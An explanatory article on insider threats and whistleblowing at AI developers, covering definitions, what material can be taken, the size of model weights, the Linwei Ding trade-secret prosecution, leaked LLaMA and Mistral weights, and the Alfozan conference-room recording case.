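# Insider threats and whistleblowing at AI developers

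## Who counts as an insider, and what can an insider take or reveal?

AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French firm Mistral, are companies that design and train large AI models. People who work for or alongside these companies can access material that outsiders cannot: the trained models, the software and hardware designs behind them, and records of what went wrong in testing. Some insiders have copied such material for themselves or for a competitor. Others have used what they saw to warn managers, regulators or the public about a danger. Security specialists study the copying as insider threat, while lawyers and journalists call the warnings whistleblowing. The two subjects have largely separate literatures, but they concern the same people and access, and often the same documents.

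An insider is anyone with authorised access to a developer's premises, systems or information, including employees, contractors, suppliers and trusted partners such as outside safety testers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises companies on protecting themselves, uses a broader definition. Its *Defining Insider Threats* gives as examples a repair person with a badge, anyone to whom the organisation has supplied a computer, and people who know the organisation's costs, strategy or weaknesses. CISA also counts people whose access has ended, which matters a good deal at an AI developer because researchers who resign still have the knowledge they gained there.

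Insider threat is the risk that an insider harms the organisation through theft, sabotage or carelessness, or under pressure from others. The Intelligence and National Security Alliance, a US association for the intelligence and security field, includes people who act "wittingly, or unwittingly" in its definition (INSA 2015). CISA separates negligence, where someone knows a rule and ignores it, such as by holding a secure door open for a stranger, from accidents, such as clicking on a link in a fraudulent email. Outsiders can also work through an insider. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, listed 38 ways of attacking a developer to steal its models, including bribery, extortion and getting a chosen candidate hired.

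RAND based its assessments partly on interviews with 32 experts, who generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. This view reflects their judgement rather than a count of incidents, and only two of them specialised in insider threats. However, 14 were senior staff at leading AI companies and had reason to know how their own firms worked.

CISA revised its guide to insider threats in September 2026. The new edition adds material on AI, remote work and employees who leave against their will, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reported that the AI material covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive people.

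### Theft, carelessness, leaks and whistleblowing

Insider threats and whistleblowing cover four kinds of conduct. In deliberate theft, an insider copies material for their own or someone else's benefit. A careless insider exposes material unintentionally. A leaker passes internal information to the press or a rival without permission. A whistleblower reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. These categories differ mainly in the insider's purpose and who receives the material, and otherwise in what the material contains.

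Suppose a safety researcher emails an address outside the company an internal test report showing that a new model gives useful help with a weapon. If she mistypes the address and the report reaches a competitor, it is an accident, and CISA uses almost the same example of one. If she sends it to the competitor hoping for a job, it is both theft and a leak. If she sends it to a government office that handles such risks, it is whistleblowing. Sending it to a newspaper is a leak, and also whistleblowing if she wants to expose the danger and thinks publicity will make someone act.

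The company's email log would show much the same event every time: one sender, one file, one external address. Rex Booth, security chief at the software firm SailPoint, makes a related point in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*. When somebody uses legitimate credentials, he argues, it is very hard to tell malice from a simple mistake or from a hijacked account. (Booth would also count AI agents as insiders, which goes further than CISA's guide explicitly does.)

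The security definitions don't settle whether a whistleblower is an insider threat either. CISA's list of harmful insider behaviour includes "unauthorized disclosure of information" alongside espionage and sabotage, with no exception for a disclosure that exposes a danger. INSA's definition covers acts that break law or policy, so breaking a company rule can be enough. A security team could therefore treat someone as a threat even though a court would later protect them. OpenAI's disputed dismissals of researchers in 2026 for sharing information raise this problem in practice.

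### What a developer holds

Most of what an insider could take or reveal belongs to one of six groups.

| What the developer holds | What it consists of | Why it matters outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers a model learns in training | Whoever holds a copy, with suitable hardware and software, can run the model |
| Source code | The programs that train, test and run models | It saves a rival engineering work and can show an attacker where the weak points are |
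| Training methods and model architectures | The recipe for training, and the structure a model has before training starts | A rival can build a similar model with fewer failed experiments |
| Chip and data-centre designs | Plans for processors and for the systems that join thousands of them together | They make training faster and cheaper for whoever can build from them |
| Business plans | Costs, prices, customers, release dates | A competitor can undercut an offer or time its own release |
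| Safety information | Test results, incident records, known failures | Regulators and the public can learn of a danger; an attacker can learn what to try |

Some of these are easier to take than others. An architecture takes up little space, and RAND points out that it can leave a company over a network or in an engineer's memory. Many employees also need to know it, including the researchers who look for improvements and the engineers who make the model run efficiently. Training data is also a weaker secret, because developers often collect it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers and so do not have exclusive control of it. Hardware designs fill many documents, and the US prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, concerned files about the company's chips and data centres.

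Safety information differs from the other five groups, where the usual worry is that somebody outside will get a copy. When a model fails a safety test, the greater harm may come from nobody outside hearing of it. But the details of the test may themselves be dangerous if they include the questions that drew out the harmful answer. A single report can therefore contain both findings that the public has an interest in knowing and details that it has an interest in keeping secret.

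### Why weights differ from the rest

Training a large model adjusts an enormous quantity of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model gives good answers. The weights are the product of the developer's whole investment. To reproduce them without theft, a rival needs the data, computing power, improved methods and staff. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief who has the weights needs only the architecture, which might be possible to infer from the structure of the weights, and enough computing power to run the model, which costs far less than training it.

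The developer also cannot supervise a stolen copy. A company that offers a model over the internet can watch how customers use it, refuse requests and close accounts. It can do none of this with a copy on someone else's machines, and RAND judged that a thief could abuse such a model without restrictions or monitoring. The developer cannot recall the copy either, and training a better model does not disable the stolen one the way changing a password disables the old one. By 2024, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model of its day had "irreversibly leaked", citing press reports about a language model from Meta in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

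How large is the thing that an insider would have to carry? Mistral Large 4, which Mistral announced on 6 October 2026, makes a convenient example because its size is public. According to Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026), the technical documentation gives 1.05 trillion parameters. The size of the file then depends on how precisely a computer stores each number. Two bytes per parameter is a common choice, and engineers often compress to one byte with little loss:

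- 1.05 trillion parameters × 1 byte = 1.05 trillion bytes, or 1.05 terabytes
- 1.05 trillion parameters × 2 bytes = 2.1 trillion bytes, or 2.1 terabytes

Either version fits on a four-terabyte portable drive, which a person can buy in a shop and carry in a pocket. The model uses only 49 billion of its parameters at a time, because it selects groups of them to suit each piece of text. This reduces the computation needed to run the model but not the size of a full copy, which must include every group.

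Engineers can shrink the file further by storing each parameter in four bits, or half a byte, which by the same arithmetic gives 525 gigabytes. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* lists the actual four-bit file at about 610 gigabytes, probably because such formats keep some of the numbers at higher precision. Smaller versions exist, down to 233 gigabytes, but Lautier found no public measurement of how much quality they lose.

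Training the model took far longer than copying it would. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reported roughly two months of training on 4,000 Nvidia processors; Exame's figure is 3,800. If all of them ran throughout, a single processor would need between 630 and 670 years to do the same work. A one-gigabit-per-second network connection could transfer the one-byte version in about two hours and twenty minutes.

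Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral put the weights on the Hugging Face website for anyone to download on 29 October 2026. The example therefore illustrates the model's size but not theft. It also shows that copying a model is easier than running it. Mistral recommends four Nvidia data-centre processors for the compressed version, and Lautier notes that even an Apple desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory cannot hold it. These requirements would stop a lone employee from making much use of the file at home, but they would hardly hinder a rival company or a government, the recipients who worry security planners most.

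RAND expects the size of large models to make unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent, and notes that most work with weights does not require an employee to read out the whole file. A developer can let staff use a model without letting them copy it, but an engineer has to know an architecture to work on it. This is one reason RAND built its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, around weights.

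### What the law calls a secret, and what staff promise

A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Unpublished weights can fit the description easily; those of Mistral Large 4 ceased to fit it on the day of their release. US state and federal law both forbid wrongful disclosure, and an employee who discloses a trade secret may face a lawsuit or a criminal charge, as LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains. (LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, is a legal research group.)

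Contracts restrict more than trade secret law does. A confidentiality agreement, often called an NDA, forbids an employee to disclose the employer's non-public information, even if it has no commercial value. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even criticism based on publicly known facts. A company can also use vested equity, meaning shares or share-like units that an employee has already earned, as leverage. News broke in 2024 that OpenAI had made departing staff choose between signing such terms and giving up their vested equity. OpenAI apologised and promised to drop the provisions from future contracts.

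A protected disclosure is a report that the law shields from punishment because of its content, its recipient and the reporter's reasonable belief. Such punishment, called retaliation, can include dismissal, demotion or a lawsuit. All whistleblowers report wrongdoing or danger, but not all make protected disclosures. For example, someone who correctly warns a newspaper about a danger may have no legal protection.

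Secrecy at an AI developer serves the public as well as shareholders, and whistleblower protections must take that into account. LawAI, which favours stronger protection, concedes that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let a company obtain a competitor's weights by hiring one employee with access to them. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help a hostile group or foreign power reproduce it.

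But secrecy can also hide the danger. LawAI imagines a company whose own tests show that its model, with a little manipulation, gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway. Outsiders may have no way of learning about the results, and the employee who ran the test has signed a broad confidentiality agreement. A court might refuse to enforce the agreement against her, but she can't be sure beforehand, and LawAI thinks the doubt alone can keep people silent.

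The problem, then, is how a developer can prevent the theft of its weights without also blocking warnings from employees. Some measures against theft would hardly affect the employee in LawAI's example. An alarm set for terabyte-sized transfers, for instance, would not go off for a ten-page test report. But a contract that forbids disclosing any internal information prohibits sharing the report as well as the weights.

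## What have insiders copied from AI developers?

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the computers that train Google's AI models. None of the charges concerned model weights. The trial and the rulings after it show in unusual detail what he copied, how he went unnoticed, and what prosecutors have to prove in such a case.

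### Ding's work at Google

Ding, whose colleagues knew him as Leon, joined Google in 2019 after working for two chip-design companies. According to The Wire China, he was a mid-level engineer whose job gave him access to internal documents on AI processors, both Google's own Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). He worked on clustering, among other problems. A large model does not fit on a single chip, so engineers connect thousands of chips and split the computation among them. This can cut training time from years to possibly weeks.

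He took notes about work and his own life from his first day. He also regularly copied text and screenshots from Google's internal network into notes on his company laptop. On 21 May 2022 he moved 129 of these files to a private cloud account. He uploaded more in each of the next two months, bringing the total to nearly 600 documents, 55 of which the government later called trade secrets. He kept uploading files until the spring of 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reported that prosecutors told the jury his indirect way of copying had bypassed Google's internal monitoring.

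Published totals differ because some cover everything Ding transferred and others cover only the alleged trade secrets. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* puts the full transfer at 1,255 documents, or an estimated 14,000 pages. The criminal case was about the 105 of those documents that prosecutors called trade secrets, which ran to 2,425 pages by The Wire China's count.

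According to the Justice Department's press release *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the documents explained the architecture of Google's TPU chips and systems and the workings of its GPU systems. They also covered the software through which the chips communicate, the software that coordinates thousands of them as one supercomputer, and a network card that Google designed for fast communication inside these machines. A competitor with this material would still have to build the hardware and train its own model. But Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that prosecutors argued it would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process".

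### The companies he did not disclose

Ding had already been looking for work in China. He first exchanged messages with a recruiter there in August 2020, and between 2021 and early 2022 the recruiter introduced him to six companies, with little result. In May 2022, the month of the first upload, he had a video call with Yuan Ye, the chairman of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu. In June, Yuan offered him the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, about $14,000, and Ding accepted but stayed at Google.

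That August, Yuan asked Ding whether he knew Google's internal library and would tell Rongshu's engineers about it. He also asked whether confidentiality requirements applied. Ding replied, in the court's translation quoted by The Wire China, that the requirements covered the documents but not what someone knows after leaving the job. The law does let people take their general skills to a new employer, but not trade secrets they have memorised. Ding was also still working at Google and was copying the documents.

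After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Ding and Yuan planned a business to build a supercomputer for training large language models. They sought $5 million to $8 million from investors. Several well-known Chinese funds met them in April 2023, but none invested, and Ding resigned from Rongshu late that month.

In May 2023 he applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing programme that trains and funds start-ups. Prosecutors alleged that he set up a fake email account for a Google vice president he had never met and used it to supply his own reference. They also said his product demonstration was a recording of him explaining technology that Google had built. Activity logs showed that a MiraclePlus executive opened the video. MiraclePlus admitted him at the end of August, and in October he registered his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology.

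Most of Ding's contacts with the Chinese state date from that autumn. He met the state-owned Lingang Group in Shanghai and officials of a government-sponsored industrial zone in Chongqing, and he applied to a government "talent plan" in Shanghai, a programme to attract skilled people from abroad. According to the Justice Department, he wrote in his application that he planned to help China reach international standards in computing infrastructure. At a public event in Beijing in late November, he told investors that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build a computing platform on this scale. In another slide, he proposed to replicate and upgrade Google's platform and adapt it to Chinese conditions.

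### How Google found out

Google's first inquiry missed most of the copying. In early December 2023 its security staff noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files to a personal account. Some held information about employees, so the staff suspected that he was planning to leave and recruit his colleagues. A senior investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video on 8 December, while Ding was in China looking for investors. Ding said that he had no other job and wasn't looking for one, and he signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents from his own devices. Fuller closed the case. The Wire China reports that Ding had uploaded more than 14,000 pages by then.

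Three weeks later, on 29 December, Google received a tip about Ding's activities in Beijing. Investigators went back to the logs of his work laptop and found hundreds of uploads, many with file names that matched Google's codenames for its most advanced chips. Google informed the FBI within days, and agents searched his home on 6 January 2024. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting the theft, but this is true only of the final stage. The logs had recorded the uploads for about nineteen months before the tip led anyone to examine them properly.

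Ding had also drawn attention to himself by advertising Google's technology on stage. Someone who copied the same files and kept quiet might have gone undetected for longer. His absences did not expose him because, according to prosecutors, he had a former intern swipe his badge at Google's offices while he was in China.

That December he also downloaded the trade secrets from the cloud account to his own computer. The Justice Department says he did this less than two weeks before he resigned, but Bloomberg Government reported that Google dismissed him at the end of the month. The download later became important in the argument over the espionage charges.

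### The two offences

Sections 1831 and 1832 of Title 18 of the United States Code define the two main federal crimes of stealing trade secrets. They differ in who the thief means to benefit.

Section 1832, theft of trade secrets, applies to someone who takes a trade secret to use it for the economic benefit of anyone other than its owner, intending or knowing that this will injure the owner. The beneficiary can be the thief, a new employer or a start-up. The secret must relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, a requirement that Google's data centres easily meet. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison for each count.

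Section 1831, which covers economic espionage, applies to anyone who takes a trade secret intending or knowing that the offence will benefit a foreign government or its instrumentality or agent. An instrumentality is an organisation that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors, so a state-owned company can qualify. Each count carries up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million.

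Neither section requires the thief to use the secret or give it to anyone. This mattered in Ding's case because prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the documents or even opened them after uploading them.

Prosecutors first charged him in March 2024 with four counts of theft. In February 2025, a grand jury replaced these with fourteen counts, according to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National In Relation To Alleged Plan To Steal*. The new indictment sorted the documents into seven categories of trade secret and charged him under both sections for each category.

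### The defence argument about company rules

Ding pleaded not guilty. His lawyer Lora Krsulich told the jury that prosecutors and Google had singled him out and were treating the company's rules for employees as criminal law. She said a person can be a bad employee without committing a crime. The defence described him as an engineer who kept notes to remember his work and explored a start-up before leaving his job, as many people in Silicon Valley do.

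The defence also argued that the documents were not trade secrets. In opening statements reported by Bloomberg Government, Krsulich said that Google had already published much of the technology in patents and had put its "Confidential" label on things that did not deserve it, such as a cartoon. She compared a single document to one piece of a jigsaw puzzle, since the value lay in the billions of dollars Google had spent building the whole system. At the end of the trial, Bloomberg Government reported, the defence added that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and suggested that Google had therefore not taken reasonable steps to keep the information secret.

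The access figure is the strongest of these points, because information is a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. But it can still be a trade secret when many people have access, if they all have a duty to keep it secret. The patents would matter only if they disclosed the same details as the documents, and the jury evidently did not think they did.

Krsulich was right that breaking a company rule is not enough for a conviction. Some of the most vivid evidence, including the badge and the second job, showed Ding deceiving his employer, which is not in itself theft of a trade secret. The jurors also had to find that the documents met the legal definition and that he had the intent section 1832 requires. This distinction also matters for an employee who copies a safety report to warn a regulator. She may break the same rule Ding broke, but she isn't trying to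 use a secret for anyone's economic benefit, and federal law separately gives immunity for some confidential reports to officials.

On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial and about three hours of deliberation, the jury found Ding guilty on all fourteen counts.

### Why the espionage counts failed

The judge, Vince Chhabria, had expressed doubts about the prosecution long before the verdict. In April 2025 he declined to promise the defence an early dismissal of the espionage charges, but said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He also ruled before the trial that prosecutors had to prove an intended or known benefit to the Chinese government. Benefit to "China as a country" or to Ding's own finances would not be enough, Courthouse News reported.

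After the verdict, the dispute was mainly about timing. The government based its theft case on the uploads between May 2022 and April 2023, but its evidence about state-controlled organisations came mainly from September 2023 onwards. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria said he found it very hard to infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did in September or October.

Prosecutors answered that a jury could reasonably find that Ding had planned to work with Chinese state bodies as early as May 2022. They also pointed to the download of December 2023, by which time he had been dealing with such bodies for months, and called it a continuation of the same crime. Chhabria thought the theft was complete once the uploads were finished, and told prosecutors that they had never presented the download to the jury as a separate theft. Ding's lawyer Grant Fondo said prosecutors could have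 fixed this "with a few sentences" at trial.

In June Chhabria rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. On 29 June he also denied Ding's request for an acquittal or a new trial, but put off deciding whether Ding intended to benefit China's government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

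Chhabria set aside all seven espionage convictions on 20 August 2026. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes him as reasoning that no rational jury could find beyond reasonable doubt that Ding knew or intended, during the months of the uploads, that the Chinese government would benefit. Reuters reported that he let the seven theft convictions stand because he found the evidence for them sufficient.

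The dates explain why the two results differed. For theft, prosecutors needed only an intended beneficiary other than Google, and Ding was talking to Rongshu in the month he began uploading. For espionage, they needed a government beneficiary during the same period, and the clearest evidence of one dated from months later. Chhabria's main objection was that Ding's contacts with the state-owned firm and the talent plan came after the theft at issue. The Next Web instead attributed the ruling to Ding's links being with companies rather than the state, which leaves out those contacts.

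Ding's clumsiness may also have helped him. The order called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. In *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, the lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) argue that poor timing and ineptitude can weaken the proof that a defendant meant to help a foreign government.

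### Sentence, appeals and sanctions

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement, saying that Ding was the main carer for his eight-year-old son, that his career was over and that he might be deported. Chhabria replied that a sentence without prison would not reflect the seriousness of the offence or deter others. He described the theft in court as a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", less than two weeks after calling it feeble in an order.

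Ding must also pay about $189,000 for Google's losses, plus a fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a fine of $2,500, while Mint reports $25,000. Both are far below the maximum of $250,000 for each theft count.

The Justice Department is appealing the decision to throw out Ding's espionage convictions, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). An appeals court could restore those convictions without a second trial because the jury had already found him guilty. Ding is also appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

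On 19 October 2026, the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. It said that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in, or benefited from, significant theft of trade secrets, and that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed capital in exchange for a stake. The Wire China reports that Ding signed an agreement in November 2023 giving MiraclePlus 7 percent, but MiraclePlus denies having invested, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and denied that the country's progress in AI had anything to do with theft. The executive branch can impose sanctions without proof beyond reasonable doubt, so they do not supply the proof that Chhabria found missing in the espionage case.

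### Accusations against other engineers and a rival

Other disputes about insiders have produced accusations but no evidence comparable to that in the Ding trial. xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The suit is civil, and xAI seeks court orders and compensation rather than a prison sentence.

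A month later xAI sued OpenAI itself, alleging that OpenAI had recruited xAI staff to get xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied the accusation. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the complaint but allowed xAI to file a revised one. Even if a new employee brought files from his old job, that alone would not show that his new employer had asked for or used them.

Also in 2026, US prosecutors charged engineers who had worked at Google with stealing trade secrets, some of which they allegedly sent to Iran. Under the Ding ruling, a charge of economic espionage would require proof that the defendants knew or intended, when they took the material, that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Proof that they sent it abroad would not be enough by itself.

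### Weights that trusted recipients let out

The two best-known leaks of model weights, both counted in RAND's 2024 study, happened after the developers had given copies to people outside their companies. Meta offered its LLaMA language model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week a link to download the weights was circulating publicly.

In January 2024, an unreleased Mistral model appeared on the Hugging Face website. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version of an older model. Monitoring Mistral's own staff more closely would not have prevented the leak.

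No court in these cases has found that an employee stole the weights of a leading model. Such a theft could still have happened, since a developer may fail to notice one or choose not to announce it. Google closed its first inquiry into Ding without discovering most of his copying.

| Who | What was taken | For whom | How it came to light | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google engineer | Documents on AI chips, data-centre systems and the software that runs them | His own start-up, according to prosecutors; no evidence that he passed the documents on | A tip about his activities in Beijing, after a first inquiry missed most of the copying | Seven theft convictions and a sentence of one day under a year; seven espionage convictions set aside; both sides appealing |
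| Xuechen Li, former xAI engineer | Allegedly, confidential files about Grok | Allegedly, for use at OpenAI | xAI's lawsuit of August 2025 | Civil suit; the account of the copying is xAI's allegation |
| OpenAI, as xAI's rival | Allegedly, xAI secrets brought by recruits | Allegedly, OpenAI itself, which denies it | xAI's lawsuit of September 2025 | Complaint dismissed in February 2026, with permission to revise it |
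| Engineers who had worked at Google | Allegedly, trade secrets | Allegedly, recipients in Iran | US criminal charges in 2026 | Charges are accusations, not findings |
| Unnamed recipient of Meta's LLaMA | Model weights | The public | A download link in 2023 | Weights spread beyond Meta's control |
| Employee of a Mistral customer | Compressed weights of an older model | The public | A posting on Hugging Face in January 2024 | Mistral confirmed the leak |

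## How have recording devices, storage drives and chips been moved in or out of facilities?

Linwei Ding copied Google's files over a network, and the company's logs recorded the uploads. Insiders can also physically carry a recorder into a meeting room, take a drive out of a building, or send a server to a buyer who is legally barred from having it. The best-documented case at an AI developer is the prosecution of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer whom the US government accuses of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. He has pleaded not guilty, and a judge has set his trial for 20 January 2027.

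### How OpenAI found the recorder

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national and permanent US resident, joined OpenAI in July 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found the recorder in one of the company's San Francisco buildings on 30 September 2026 and concluded that it had been there for about two days. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian article that draws on the Financial Times, says that staff found it during a routine check.

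OpenAI's leaders used the room for their own meetings and for briefings with government officials and business partners. Only executives and their assistants could book it. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) reported, citing an FBI agent's affidavit, that the room had no camera at the time. Cameras elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near it on ten days in September, although he was not authorized to enter it or attend meetings there. The affidavit alleges that about six weeks before the discovery, he also asked an internal AI assistant where OpenAI usually met its external partners.

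By 5 October the conference room had a camera, which filmed Alfozan checking the place where the recorder had been. That day, security staff found a second recording device in a bag he had left elsewhere in the office. A photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* describes the 5 October footage as showing him planting a recorder, but OpenAI had found the conference room recorder five days earlier.

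OpenAI reported the matter to the FBI, which arrested Alfozan on 9 October. The company dismissed him the same day. In a statement quoted in Quinn's *Saudi OpenAI employee charged with bugging ChatGPT owner's headquarters*, OpenAI said it had used its own models to examine the device and work out who had planted it. It also said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

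That assurance covers only three kinds of material. Someone listening to an executive meeting can learn about business plans, research directions and the terms of a deal without opening a protected file. According to the affidavit, meetings in that room typically covered much the same subjects.

### What the charge covers

Alfozan faces one count of intercepting oral communications under the federal Wiretap Act, which carries up to five years in prison. The 27 October indictment does not charge him with economic espionage or theft of trade secrets, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*.

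The offence is simpler to prove than the ones in Ding's case. It consists of deliberately using, or trying to use, a device to capture a private conversation. A jury does not have to decide whether the conversation contained a trade secret or whom the defendant wanted to help. Because an attempt is enough, prosecutors could also bring the charge before they knew whether the recorder had worked. They did not know in October, when Gioino reported that OpenAI had copied the recorder's memory card but could not recover or decrypt any of its files.

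The federal Wiretap Act also distinguishes participants in a conversation from outsiders, and a participant may usually record it. California generally requires everyone's consent if the conversation is confidential. Prosecutors say Alfozan recorded meetings that he did not attend and had no right to attend. An employee who records her own conversation with a manager who dismisses a safety warning would therefore be in a different position under federal law, though she might still break state law and company rules.

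### What officials said at the arrest

The officials who announced the arrest spoke of foreign threats and technology theft as well as eavesdropping. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said that the intelligence community was protecting American intellectual property "from foreign threats". FBI Director Kash Patel said Alfozan had allegedly set out to capture sensitive discussions of OpenAI's "super intelligence technology", and called protecting such work one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. Craig Missakian, the US Attorney in San Francisco, spoke of prosecuting people who "seek to steal our technology, as alleged in the complaint".

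The complaint charged Alfozan only with interception and did not accuse him of working for a foreign government. It described the room's meetings as highly confidential, which supports Patel's point about the kind of information at risk. The US Department of Justice's press release described the recorder's contents as encrypted, but the FBI agent said in a sworn affidavit only that they might be.

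The charge was still the same two months after the recorder was found, though officials may have had reasons for suspicion that they left out of the complaint, and an investigation can lead to further charges.

### The alleged Saudi contacts

Prosecutors described Alfozan's connections to Saudi Arabia mainly to persuade the court that he might flee. In October they alleged that he and a Saudi royal often exchanged WhatsApp messages. The two discussed AI projects in the kingdom, according to *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), an article from Focal News, a small local outlet. It quotes a May 2026 message in which the royal told Alfozan that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the US did. He allegedly replied "100", which usually means full agreement.

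Gioino reported that Alfozan, his wife and a third family member had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors say his wife and infant son left in October on business-class tickets that a Saudi military official had bought, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office was in contact with*.

The allegations about his work relate more closely to the recordings. Prosecutors say that in August and September he was in touch with staff of the Saudi communications ministry and with the minister, Abdullah Alswaha. They also say he repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI software tool, for details of the company's meetings with the ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Antena 3 reports that he looked for information, including internal messages, about a visit by ministry officials to OpenAI on 9 September.

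Alfozan had ordinary reasons to know Saudi officials. He was OpenAI's only Saudi employee, the Saudi press had celebrated him as a technology pioneer, and the minister attended a round table he hosted in San Francisco that September. Networking doesn't explain his searches for internal messages about the officials' visit as easily, but he may have been curious about a visit from his own government. None of the court filings quoted in these reports accuses him of giving a recording to a Saudi official or anyone else.

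Alfozan's lawyers deny that he was stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. In a filing of 20 November, they said he had "no special or covert ties to the Saudi government" and had cooperated with investigators, even giving them access to his phone, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*. Antena 3 reports that they explain the recorder by saying he was an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. That explanation might answer a charge of espionage, but it is a weaker answer to the interception charge, which does not require a plan to use what he heard.

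### The 540 recordings

The evidence changed considerably in November. On 17 November, Vince Chhabria, the judge who had also presided over Ding's case, set the trial date after the defence asked for a speedy trial. Constantin (2026), in *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January*, reported Chhabria's concern that the defence was not receiving all the evidence it should. Chhabria also questioned whether Alfozan should stay in custody if the government had nothing to support a more serious charge.

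That same week, prosecutors conceded that they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, trade-secret theft or work for a foreign state. Alfozan's lawyers cited this statement in their request for bail. The prosecutors replied that the request wrongly presumed the investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), a blog post that relays CNBC's reporting.

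Their filing of 23 November described hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including recordings of dozens of meetings or conversations at OpenAI during September. They said many of these involved "what may be trade secrets". Alfozan had allegedly sorted the files by date, named them by subject and made AI transcripts of some. He had also uploaded at least some of the recordings to Dropbox. At least one captured a meeting between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government. Investigators also found a photograph on his phone of what appeared to be the confidential terms of a partnership between OpenAI and another company.

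The next day the prosecutor Nick Parker told the court that one of Alfozan's devices held 540 recordings. Prosecutors identified dozens of them as OpenAI meetings.

The recorder that OpenAI found had been in the room for about two days, but prosecutors say the recordings come from throughout September. If so, most of the OpenAI recordings must have been made earlier or with another device, without OpenAI noticing.

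Parker also said investigators had found evidence that Alfozan "had trade-secret material on his computer". This and what prosecutors had said a week earlier can both be true, despite the apparent contradiction, because having secret material is not by itself theft of a trade secret. As in Ding's case, prosecutors would also need to prove what Alfozan intended to do with it. They might also have examined the recordings more closely between the two statements.

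To support an espionage charge, prosecutors would have to show that Alfozan intended the Saudi government to benefit or knew that it would. The timing problem that undid Ding's espionage convictions might matter less here, because prosecutors say Alfozan was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government "at the same time" as he was recording. But that contact does not show what he intended to do with the recordings.

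### Bail and what followed

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse had refused bail on 19 October because he saw a significant risk that Alfozan would not return to court. He pointed to Saudi Arabia's offer to pay a "possibly limitless" amount towards the bail. Alfozan would have lost little by fleeing if a government had put up the money.

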